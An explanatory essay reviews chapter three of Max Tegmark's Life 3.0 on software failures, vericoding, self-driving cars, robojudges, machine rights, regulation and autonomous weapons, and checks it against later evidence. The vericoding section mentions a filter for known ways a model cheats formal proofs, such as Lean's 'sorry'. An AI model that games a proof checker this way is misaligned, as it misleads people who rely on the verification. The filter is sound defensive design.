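# Max Tegmark's Life 3.0 on the near future of AI: software failures, law, weapons and jobs

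## The chapter's four questions and its account of software failures

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is a popular book about what artificial intelligence could do to human life, from the next few years to the next few billion. Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. "Life 3.0" is his term for life that can redesign its own hardware and software. The third chapter is about how AI will affect society in the near future, before it can match people at every task.

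Three results had impressed Tegmark. In 2014 he watched a program from the AI company DeepMind learn the Atari game Breakout using only the score and the colors on the screen. It found a trick its programmers didn't know, which was to drill a hole through the side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game broke an ancient rule about where to play early on, and proved decisive some fifty moves later. The same year Google rebuilt its translator on neural networks, and Tegmark found that it translated better than he could between almost all pairs of languages. He expected AI to keep improving quickly for many years. He also noted that AI was still very bad at working out what a pronoun refers to, which today's chatbots do easily.

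The chapter then puts four questions:

1. How can AI systems become robust enough to do what people want without crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked?
2. How can the law become fairer and more efficient, and keep up with technology?
3. How can weapons become smarter and less likely to kill civilians without setting off an arms race?
4. How can automation make society richer without leaving people short of income or purpose?

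Tegmark's answers mix forecasts, which can turn out right or wrong, with advice and open questions. He forecasts, for example, that AI systems may soon be the best readers of medical images, and he advises spending money on safety before accidents happen. He leaves many questions open, such as whether a machine should ever have the final say on a death penalty.

### Why prevention has to come first

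People have mostly made technology safe by learning from mistakes. For example, they added seat belts and air bags to cars after crashes. Tegmark argues that this works only while accidents are rare and small enough for the benefits to outweigh them. As technology grows more powerful, a single accident, such as an accidental nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could eventually do more harm than all the good that came before it. Past that point, the safety work has to come before the first accident. He says this is why society spends more on safety for nuclear reactors than for mousetraps.

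Tegmark's logic is hard to fault, but his evidence is weaker. Society survived and learned from every accident in the chapter, and he draws his lessons from the kind of after-the-fact inquiry that he wants people to depend on less. He argues that AI extends the reach of software failures, so a crash that would be a nuisance on a desktop computer could be much more serious in a power grid or a nuclear weapons system. His argument still holds despite the objection, because he asks only for less trial and error.

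### Verification, validation, control and security

Tegmark sorts the technical work into four areas and illustrates each with old accidents, most of them involving computers that nobody would call AI.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, which Tegmark phrases as "Did I build the system right?" His financial example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, after deploying unverified software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later put the loss at over $460 million.

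The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how it happened. Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to the exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers. The eighth still had an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When flagged orders came in, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Originally, Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending child orders after the parent orders were filled, and 212 customer orders produced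 4 million trades.

"Unverified" is a fair word for this, because nobody had checked the whole system as it stood that morning, including the dead code. The new code worked wherever Knight had installed it, so a proof that it was correct would not have saved the firm. Knight's staff also had chances to step in. An internal system sent them 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those too.

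Tegmark's medical example is the Therac-25, a Canadian-built radiation machine that treated cancer patients with either a weak beam of electrons or a powerful beam of X-rays that needed a shield. Because of buggy software, technicians occasionally fired the powerful beam without the shield when they believed they had chosen the weak one, and several patients died.

Validation is the check that the specification was the right one: "Did I build the right system?" In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, share prices went haywire for about half an hour, with some swinging between one cent and $100,000. Tegmark attributes this to a mistaken assumption rather than a bug. Trading programs from many companies worked as written and would all have passed verification, but their programmers had assumed that if an exchange's computer reported a price of one cent, the share was really worth that.

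In this chapter, control means a human operator's ability to monitor a running system and change what it does. Control failed in the blackout of August 14, 2003, when about 55 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Overloaded lines had touched untrimmed trees, a minor problem that operators could have contained by redistributing power. They didn't know they needed to, because a software bug had disabled the alarm in an Ohio control room. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators concluded from a warning light that a safety valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The valve had stuck open, and the reactor partly melted down.

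These categories overlap more than the chapter suggests. The blackout began with a bug, which is a verification failure, and led to a loss of control. The light at Three Mile Island worked as its designers intended, but they had built the wrong light, so it was also a validation failure. The labels are more useful for naming the research that might have helped than for sorting accidents into separate groups.

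The fourth area, security, is protection against deliberate attack, as opposed to accidental failure. Tegmark writes that he rolls his eyes at any system advertised as unhackable. He says AI systems need to be unhackable before anyone puts them in charge of weapons or critical infrastructure, but he sees little sign that defenders are winning. The physicist Brian Keating therefore seems to have misread the chapter in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* (2018), a review for Physics Today, where he took Tegmark to suggest that future AI will be "immune to software bugs". The closest Tegmark comes to this is a remark that seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers have checked mathematically, will never show its users a "blue screen of death". But seL4 is conventional software, and Tegmark expects verification to get harder as AI systems keep learning and so keep changing their behavior.

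A large failure since the book came out fits his scheme well. On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, disrupting airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file that defined 21 inputs for a certain kind of threat check, when the code that supplied the inputs provided only 20. For months this did no harm, because every earlier update had a wildcard in the 21st position, meaning "match anything", and the program never read the missing value. The company's twelve automated test cases had the same wildcard. The July update required a real comparison in that position, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed the machine. CrowdStrike's separate program for vetting updates was also written for 21 inputs, and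 the company had not released the update in stages, which would have limited the damage.

This was a verification failure. Two parts of one system used different values for the same number, and no test could expose the mismatch. The failure is weaker evidence for Tegmark's larger argument, because people could still learn from the mistake in the old way, though only after it had done great damage. Ten days later, the number of Windows computers on which CrowdStrike's program was online had returned to about 99% of its level before the update, and the company had begun adding the missing checks and staged releases.

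### Vericoding

Testing can show that a program has bugs but rarely that it has none, because nobody can try every input. Formal verification can show that a program has none, using a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification. But proving a program correct has always taken far more human work than writing it, so hardly anyone does it.

Tegmark has since worked on this problem himself. He is last author on *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models could write both a program and the proof that it meets a human-written specification. The paper calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain English and accepts the result without a guarantee that the code is correct.

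The process starts with the specification. For a program that adds two binary numbers, the specification requires that the inputs and output be strings of zeros and ones, and that the output's value equal the sum of the two inputs' values. It doesn't describe how to carry a digit. A language model then writes the program and the proof together, and may change the program to make the proof easier. Next, a filter looks for known ways of cheating, such as the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a proof blank in the proof language Lean. If the filter finds nothing, a proof checker examines the result. When either step fails, the error messages go back to the model, which got five attempts in most of these tests.

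The user does not have to read the program or the proof. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared producing them to finding a needle in a haystack, which is hard even though anyone can recognize the needle once it is found. He put the size of a proof checker at 300 lines of Python. That figure fits Lean better than Dafny, a language in which a large automatic solver does much of the proving and the user has to trust the solver as well.

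The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the Lean set included thousands of problems that the others lacked. Success on the easier task of proving that existing Dafny code is correct rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Those were off-the-shelf general-purpose models, and researchers have since built systems for the task. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, built a system that drafts a proof and revises it using the verifier's feedback. It verified 725 of the 782 programs in a standard Dafny collection, or 92.7%, which was 6.5 percentage points above the strongest earlier baseline they cite but still short of the 96%. In Lean tests described in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), one AI agent proved all 32 of the sound problems in one collection and 159 of 183 in another. The agent had to produce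 only the proofs, so these scores don't compare directly with the 27%. Most of these tasks involve a single function, whereas real software has many parts that depend on one another. *Vero* (2026) therefore tests agents on whole repositories, and counts one as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it, because a missing proof may mean that the code is wrong. Tegmark's own group has taken on a project of that size, the messaging app Signal.

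All of this is verification. A proof shows that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification is the right one. Bursuc and colleagues found that a handful of specifications in their own benchmark had trivial solutions. In some cases, the people who wrote them had left out part of what their plain-language description asked for, so a program could satisfy the formal version while doing nothing useful. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* also reports faulty entries in the two Lean collections, and Breen and colleagues found that passing the verifier and passing ordinary runtime tests measure different things. In the Flash Crash, a trading program with a flawless proof would still have acted on the one-cent price unless its specification covered absurd prices.

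Tegmark's larger proposal is to stop deploying the most powerful neural networks. People would instead use them to discover algorithms, have them write those algorithms as provably correct code, and run only the code. This would avoid his 2017 worry about systems that keep learning, because the part that learns would never control anything. The proposal rests on his conjecture that the fraction of its knowledge a system can write down grows with intelligence. His evidence is that cats can't write down anything they know, while people can write down a modest fraction. Even if he is right, somebody still has to supply the specification. One for binary addition takes a few lines, but it is far from clear what one for driving safely through a city would look like.

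### Two hopes: safer roads and better diagnosis

In this chapter, Tegmark is most hopeful about AI in driving. He reports a widespread belief that, because human error causes almost all crashes, self-driving cars could eliminate at least 90% of road deaths. That reasoning overlooks the errors self-driving cars can make themselves. In his examples, a Google car pulled out in front of a bus because its software predicted that the bus would yield, and a Tesla's software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, in a crash that killed the driver.

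The belief is also hard to test because road deaths are rare. The United States has a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to cover many hundreds of millions of miles before anyone could measure a 90% drop.

His other road statistic has not held up. In a footnote he wrote that Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had been found to cut crashes by 40% "when turned on". The figure came from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which had compared crashes before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering component. NHTSA counted all miles driven after installation, whether or not drivers had turned the system on, so the footnote misdescribed the figure from the start.

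The 40% figure later proved unreliable. Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistics firm, sued for the data and got it 641 days after first asking. Its 2019 report, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, shows where the 40% came from. NHTSA counted 86 crashes with airbag deployments in about 65 million miles before Autosteer was installed, and 192 in about 236 million miles afterward. The rate therefore fell from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles, a drop of 39%. But for many cars Tesla had not reported the mileage at which it installed the software, and NHTSA left out the miles it could not classify as before or after installation. Most of the missing miles belonged to cars with very little recorded driving before installation. Leaving them out made the distance driven before installation too short and the crash rate for that period too high,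 so the rate appeared to fall.

Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete records. Among those, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is not good evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous. The firm itself adds "if these data are to be believed", and its statistical model gave the odd result that driving more miles made a crash less likely. NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the report. The sensible conclusion is that the data support neither a 40% reduction nor any other figure.

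Tegmark forecasts that AI systems may soon be the best experts at reading medical images. He cites a 2015 Dutch study in which a computer matched radiologists at finding prostate cancer on MRI scans, and a 2016 Stanford study in which AI beat pathologists at diagnosing lung cancer from microscope images. Both tasks start from a finished image, but a doctor must first decide which questions to ask and which tests to order.

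As Tegmark describes them, both studies compared the computer's accuracy with the specialists', not how patients fared afterwards. He hopes AI will improve care. He cites a US government study that linked bad hospital care to more than 100,000 deaths a year, and calls the moral case for medical AI arguably even stronger than the case for self-driving cars. But showing that AI improves care takes a trial on real patients, not just a test of accuracy on images.

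## Courts, liability and machine rights

Tegmark considers both how courts apply laws and what the laws should say. He begins with courts, which many people associate with long delays, high costs and occasional injustice. He writes that a trial can be viewed abstractly as a computation that takes in evidence and laws and outputs a decision. Some scholars therefore dream of automating trials with "robojudges", his word for AI systems that decide legal cases.

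Every copy of a robojudge could be identical, so all defendants would face the same judge. It wouldn't tire, and it could have the technical knowledge each case required, whether about patents or forensic science. A court could run one copy for each pending case and give each case as much time as it needed. Tegmark expects cheaper, faster courts to be fairer too, because a startup could then afford to take on a billionaire's lawyers.

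Tegmark's example of human bias is the trial of Byron De La Beckwith, who murdered the civil rights leader Medgar Evers in 1963. Two all-white Mississippi juries failed to convict him in 1964, and he was convicted only in 1994, on essentially the same physical evidence. But the bias was in the juries, so a robojudge would have helped only if it had also replaced the jury, which is a much bigger change than automating the judge.

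Tegmark also has doubts about robojudges. They could have bugs, and hackers would have a strong incentive to attack a system that decides prison terms and awards of millions of dollars. Neural networks often outperform programs that are easier to understand, but a convicted person deserves a better explanation than that the system learned from a lot of data. Critics have also said that software that predicts reoffending is racially biased. Tegmark leaves open whether AI should advise human judges, decide cases subject to appeal to a human, or have the final say.

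### The hungry judges

Tegmark cites a study of Israeli parole hearings to show that judges are also unintentionally biased. In the study, judges denied about 35% of requests right after breakfast and over 85% right before lunch, supposedly because they were hungry. Tegmark calls the study "controversial", which understates how weak it is.

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) looked at 1,112 rulings by eight judges over fifty days. The share of favorable rulings started each session at about 65%, fell almost to zero, and returned to 65% after a food break. Of the rulings they counted as rejections, 48.4% postponed the decision rather than denying the request.

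The first problem is that the conclusion depends on the order of the cases being unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed lawyers, court staff and a judge from the parole panel, and learned that the panel tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for lawyers. But Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that they did not report whether it got smaller.

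The effect is also suspiciously large. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) puts the drop at 1.96 standard deviations. Lakens (2017) argued in *Impossibly hungry judges* that if hunger affected people's minds this much, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45. Danziger and colleagues had tentatively suggested mental depletion as the mechanism, but when 23 laboratories tested it, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

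Glöckner then simulated a judge who never gets hungry or makes a mistake, but who won't start a case that would run past the break. In the Israeli data, favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavorable cases fit into the session but only 12% of the favorable ones. The last rulings before a break are therefore mostly unfavorable, and the postponed favorable cases come up first in the next session. The simulated curve looked much like the real one, which shows that the pattern can appear without any bias. The simulation doesn't prove that the Israeli judges were managing their time, and it assumes they could roughly guess how long the next case would take.

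Some evidence even points the other way. In *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) analyzed roughly half a million cases and found that Muslim judges acquitted more often when the daily fast was longer. Each extra hour of fasting raised acquittals by about 10%, a result that Wu (2026) reproduced from the same data. Ramadan fasting is a religious practice and not simply going without food, so this doesn't directly refute the Israeli study, but it casts doubt on the assumption that hunger makes judges harsher.

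Chatziathanasiou complains that people who want AI in courts keep citing the hungry judges study, which makes human courts look worse than they are and almost any machine look like an improvement. Other research better supports Tegmark's broader premise that irrelevant things sway judges.

### What "unbiased" could mean

Tegmark also assumes that a program could apply the law in a "truly unbiased fashion". For software that predicts reoffending, "unbiased" can have at least two conflicting meanings.

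Suppose a program predicts which prisoners will reoffend in two groups of 1,000. In the first group 50% will reoffend, and in the second 20%. In both groups, the program flags 60% of the prisoners who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend. A flagged prisoner is therefore equally likely to reoffend in either group, which sounds fair.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
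| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 (40%) | 80 (10%) |

A person in the first group who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to get a flag as a similar person in the second. The program didn't need to know anyone's group for this to happen. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that it follows from arithmetic:

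wrongly flagged rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of the group who will reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. If v and s are the same for both groups but p differs, the rate at which the program wrongly flags people has to differ too.

The program could instead flag only 50 innocent people in the first group, bringing the rate down to 10%. But if it still flagged 300 future reoffenders there, 86% of the people it flagged would reoffend, against 60% in the second group, so a flag would be stronger evidence of reoffending in the first group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. A score can't satisfy their three conditions for fairness at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly.

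American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker answered that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both sides could be right, because they were measuring different kinds of equality. A better program would make fewer mistakes, but as long as it makes any, somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more for justice, and running identical copies of the software doesn't settle that.

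### Language models as judges

Anyone can now give a computer the papers in a case and get back a readable judgment, which nobody could do when Tegmark wrote. The law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran have compared language models with American federal judges by giving the models cases that other researchers had already given to the judges.

*Judge AI* (2026), first released in January 2025, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment. The original researchers had varied whether precedent favored upholding the conviction and whether the defendant was likable, which should have made no difference. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 100 times and compared it with 31 judges and 91 law students. When precedent favored upholding the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld it every time, as did about 91% of the students but only about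 40% of the judges. These percentages are rough because there were so few judges. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the longest documents because the full texts were too long for it.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary case. A woman badly hurt in a car crash was owed $750,000 for pain and suffering under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the sum at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. Under Wyoming's firm rule, it was the law of the state where the crash happened. Under South Dakota's looser standard, it was, in the experimenters' view, the law of the state where both people lived. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, and the 61 judges did so 52% of the time.

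The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Posner and Saran aren't sure that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The judges also had just 50 minutes, and many seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% applied it, though 46% should have under the experimenters' reading of the law. Their reluctance was not unusual, since fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on this kind of damages. Kansas's did so in 2019, after the experiment.

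These results support Tegmark's hope that a machine could apply the law consistently, but only for some models. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while other models scored between 50% and 92%. GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, so a plaintiff's damages could depend on which model the court used. Posner and Saran also cite a study in which some models, when asked the same legal questions again, gave inconsistent answers to up to half of them, even on the setting meant to remove randomness.

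Other tests have had mixed results as well. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences given by models and judges, and every model came closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves did. That shows consistency, but if the judges share a bias, a model close to their average shares it too. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), high status and other irrelevant advantages swayed five models less than they sway people. But the models were more prone than people to think better of someone for being a victim.

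People may not want a judge who obeys the law perfectly. Posner noted in an April 2026 lecture that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he also warned that the reasons an AI gives may not be the ones behind its decision. Tegmark worried in 2017 about inscrutable networks that gave no reasons, and a similar problem remains now that AI gives excellent ones, because they may have nothing to do with how it decided.

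In practice, institutions have stayed near the cautious end of Tegmark's range. Surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way, but in February 2026 a US appeals court warned that AI must not replace legal judgment (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026). Private arbitration, which settles disputes outside the courts, has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases without a live hearing (2025). The association trained it on more than 1,500 past awards (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Dominic Sinnott, of the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that both sides must opt in. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues it. The American Arbitration Association (2025) says the system saves over 35% of the cost and 20–25% of the time. The time savings are modest compared with Tegmark's vision of hearing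 all pending cases at once, perhaps because a person still has to check every award.

Under the EU's AI Act, AI that helps judges interpret facts or apply the law is high-risk, as are similar tools for arbitration. These tools are allowed, but they are subject to duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027.

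### Who pays when a self-driving car crashes

Tegmark then discusses what the laws should say, noting that they tend to lag behind technology. For example, two programmers in the Philippines caused billions of dollars in damage with the ILOVEYOU worm and walked free because the country had no law against creating malware.

Self-driving cars raise a harder problem. If they halved the 32,000 yearly road deaths in the United States, Tegmark writes, carmakers might get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. He has a point, because nobody can tell whom the cars saved, but the families of those who still die can sue. The occupants, the owner or the manufacturer are the obvious candidates to pay. Tegmark reports that the legal scholar David Vladeck proposes a fourth, the car itself, which would be required to hold insurance. Safe models would get low premiums, and badly designed ones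 would cost too much to insure. But insurers could set the same premiums if the owner or the manufacturer bought the policy, so the car doesn't need to be the policyholder.

Lawmakers have so far kept people and companies responsible:

- **United States:** In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury decided in August 2025 who was to blame for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had been using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone. The jury put 67% of the blame on him and 33% on Tesla, which it ordered to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed.
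- **United Kingdom:** Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds that a company must answer for how an approved car drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving.
- **European Union:** The new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. When the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one.

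*Benavides* is only a partial test of Tegmark's question, because the driver was supposed to be watching the road even with Autopilot on. A car with no driver would have nobody in that role to bear 67% of the fault. The British scheme, which gives the car no rights, comes closest to what Vladeck wanted, because victims get paid without first having to work out whether a person or a program made the mistake.

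### From insurance to votes

Tegmark then asks why a machine shouldn't own money and property if a car can hold insurance. A computer could then earn money on the stock market and pay people to work for it. If AI systems became better investors than people, machines could end up owning most of the economy. He points out that corporations, which aren't human either, already do. He also asks why machines that can own property shouldn't vote. If they could, a rich program could make trillions of copies of itself and decide every election. Tegmark asks what moral basis there would be for denying machines the vote, and whether it matters if they are conscious.

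The steps from insuring machines to letting them own property, and from there to letting them vote, are weaker than they look. People insure ships and houses without letting them own anything. Corporations own property but can't vote in public elections, so a society can grant property rights without voting rights. Property ownership is the step to worry about, because a machine with money could have a lot of influence without a vote.

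Some American states have passed laws that deny personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws keep a program from owning a company in its own name, but a person can still own one and let a program make all the decisions, and most of what Tegmark describes could happen that way.

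### Fake video and privacy

More surveillance would give courts more evidence, but Tegmark also describes its risks. If the government recorded where everyone went and what they typed, it could solve many crimes, but it might also turn into a totalitarian state. Brain scans that detect lies could shorten trials, but they would let the state look into people's minds.

Tegmark also argues that once AI can make realistic videos of people committing crimes they didn't commit, innocent people may want the government to track them, because the record would give them an alibi. AI can now make such videos, but legislators have restricted the fakes instead. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's AI Act requires labels on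 deepfakes, and since December 2, 2026 it has banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs.

These laws mostly deal with humiliation and deception, not with false evidence. A person who wants to frame somebody won't label the video as fake. So Tegmark's question is still open, though people who want an alibi may not need the government, because their phones already record where they have been.

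### Regulation

The chapter mostly reports others' views on whether governments should regulate AI research itself. Some researchers opposed any regulation, saying it would delay lifesaving inventions and drive the work underground or abroad. Elon Musk argued that governments first needed insight rather than oversight, meaning officials with enough technical skill to follow AI's progress and step in later if necessary. He also thought that good safety rules could speed up a technology by preventing a public backlash.

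Tegmark's position has hardened since then. In a July 2022 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he said AI had arrived faster than he had hoped, as huge "black boxes" that nobody understood well. He compared technology companies to the tobacco industry, which had grown powerful enough to capture its regulators, and found it hard to imagine humanity deciding to stop for a while.

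In March 2023, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they wouldn't. Tegmark and Elon Musk both signed it. The laboratories didn't pause. In October 2025 the institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially everything, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. This goes well beyond asking governments for insight, but the ban wouldn't cover robojudges or self-driving cars.

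## Autonomous weapons and cyberattacks

Tegmark first presents the case for building smarter weapons. If machines fought only machines, no soldiers or civilians would have to die. Armed drones with superhuman sensors and no fear of death might also stay calm in battle and kill fewer civilians by accident. Some people even hope that AI weapons could be horrifying enough to end all war, much as they think nuclear weapons deter war between the countries that have them.

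That last hope fits badly with a weapon Tegmark describes later, a small drone that kills one person and then destroys itself so that nobody learns who sent it. Retaliation can't deter an attacker nobody can identify. The claim that machines would make fewer mistakes is more serious, and he answers it with three Cold War incidents.

### Three decisions under pressure

All three involve a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect.

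On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving toward it. The airliner was actually climbing along its usual route and transmitting a civilian signal. Tegmark blames a confusing display that didn't automatically show which planes were civilian or which were descending. When the crew checked the aircraft's status, the system reported "descending" because it had reassigned the airliner's tracking number to a distant American plane. The US Navy's inquiry put more of the blame on the crew. It found that the system had worked as designed and had recorded the airliner climbing, and that stress had probably distorted how people read the data. On either account, having a human make the final decision did not prevent the mistake.

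On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small depth charges to make it surface. The Americans had told Moscow what the charges were for, but the crew had been out of contact for days and thought war might have begun. The temperature on board had passed 45°C and men were fainting. The captain decided to fire a nuclear torpedo, but this required the consent of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Tegmark writes that a torpedo officer named Valentin Grigorievich shouted that they would die but sink the enemy. Those are the captain's first name and patronymic, so Tegmark seems to have mistaken the captain for a separate officer.

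In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The satellite seemed to be working, and protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He reported a false alarm instead, reasoning that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles. The satellite had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket flames. Tegmark dates this to September 9, about a week after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, but the usual date is September 26.

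Petrov could catch the machine's mistake because he knew something about nuclear strategy that the machine didn't take into account. The captain of the Vincennes had only minutes to decide, and what he heard matched what he already feared. A human in the loop therefore helps only if that person has an independent reason to doubt the machine and enough time and freedom to act on the doubt.

Arkhipov's case is different because he overruled a frightened captain, not bad information from a machine. Tegmark asks what would have happened if an AI had controlled the submarine, but the answer depends on the AI's instructions. An AI that could fire only on orders from Moscow would have been safer than that captain. The incident is better evidence for requiring several people to agree to a launch than for preferring people to machines.

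### The open letter of 2015

Tegmark's main worry is an arms race rather than a single accident. In July 2015 he and Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, published an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The letter excluded cruise missiles and remote-controlled drones whose targets people choose.

The letter argued that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, not decades, and that if any major military power pushed ahead with them, others would follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare or expensive raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. They would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter compared them to Kalashnikov rifles and said they would be ideal for assassinations and for killing members of one ethnic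 group. It said that replacing soldiers with machines would save lives on the side that owned them but would also make going to war easier.

The book leaves out the letter's closing demand for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which appears on the Future of Life Institute's website. Because the ban covers only "offensive" weapons, it could still allow missile defenses.

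Tegmark wanted signatures from leading researchers so that nobody could dismiss the letter as the work of pacifists. He paid online workers $54 to find the e-mail addresses of hundreds of elected fellows of the main AI association, and had them within a day. By January 2016, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers had signed, along with more than 17,000 other people. The signatures show substantial opposition within the field, but they don't establish the letter's claim that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons, since those who disagreed could ignore the e-mail.

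Tegmark also argues that a ban would serve the strongest countries. At a dinner in 2016, Henry Kissinger told him how he had persuaded President Nixon to support a ban on biological weapons. The United States was already a superpower because of its conventional and nuclear forces, so it had more to lose than gain from a new kind of arms race. Tegmark and Russell thought the same reasoning applied to autonomous weapons, which would help small rogue states and terrorists most.

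The comparison with biological weapons is weaker than it looks. Germs are slow, hard to aim and dangerous to the side that uses them, so the United States lost little by giving them up. Autonomous weapons could be very useful in ordinary battles. Tegmark himself says that a drone that reacts instantly would beat one waiting for instructions from a pilot halfway around the world. A country that expects to fight another great power has a reason to want the faster drone, even if it would also like to keep such drones away from terrorists.

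### Could a ban work?

Tegmark admits that a treaty would be hard to write. Negotiators would have to decide whether to cover weapons that blind people as well as those that kill, and whether to ban developing them or only owning them. Even an exception for defensive weapons is tricky, because an army can move some of them into enemy territory. Enforcement is harder still, because the parts have civilian uses, and a drone that delivers packages is not very different from one that delivers bombs.

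Tegmark replies that hard things can be worth attempting, and that the bans on biological and chemical weapons did good despite serious cheating because they stigmatized the weapons. But stigma matters most to governments that care about their reputation, and he fears terrorists most. A ban could still hinder terrorists by stopping the mass production that would supply the black market, though this would work better for specialized military hardware than for commercial drones with new software. Inspectors would also have trouble telling a legal weapon from an illegal one when the only difference is whether the program waits for a person's approval.

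Another objection to a ban is that engineers could make the robots ethical, for example by programming them to kill only enemy soldiers. Tegmark answers that a rule requiring all enemy robots to be ethical would be no easier to enforce than a ban. He also thinks it is inconsistent to claim that well-trained soldiers break the laws of war so often that robots would do better, while trusting dictators and terrorists to use robots lawfully.

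Tegmark's first answer is right, because ethical programming in one army doesn't affect the robots that others build. But few supporters of ethical robots need to believe that terrorists will behave well. They can say that good armies kill civilians mainly through fear and confusion, which a machine might reduce, while terrorists kill them on purpose. So Tegmark shows that ethical robots wouldn't stop the weapons from spreading, but not that a law-abiding army would be wrong to use them.

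### Were humans still in the loop?

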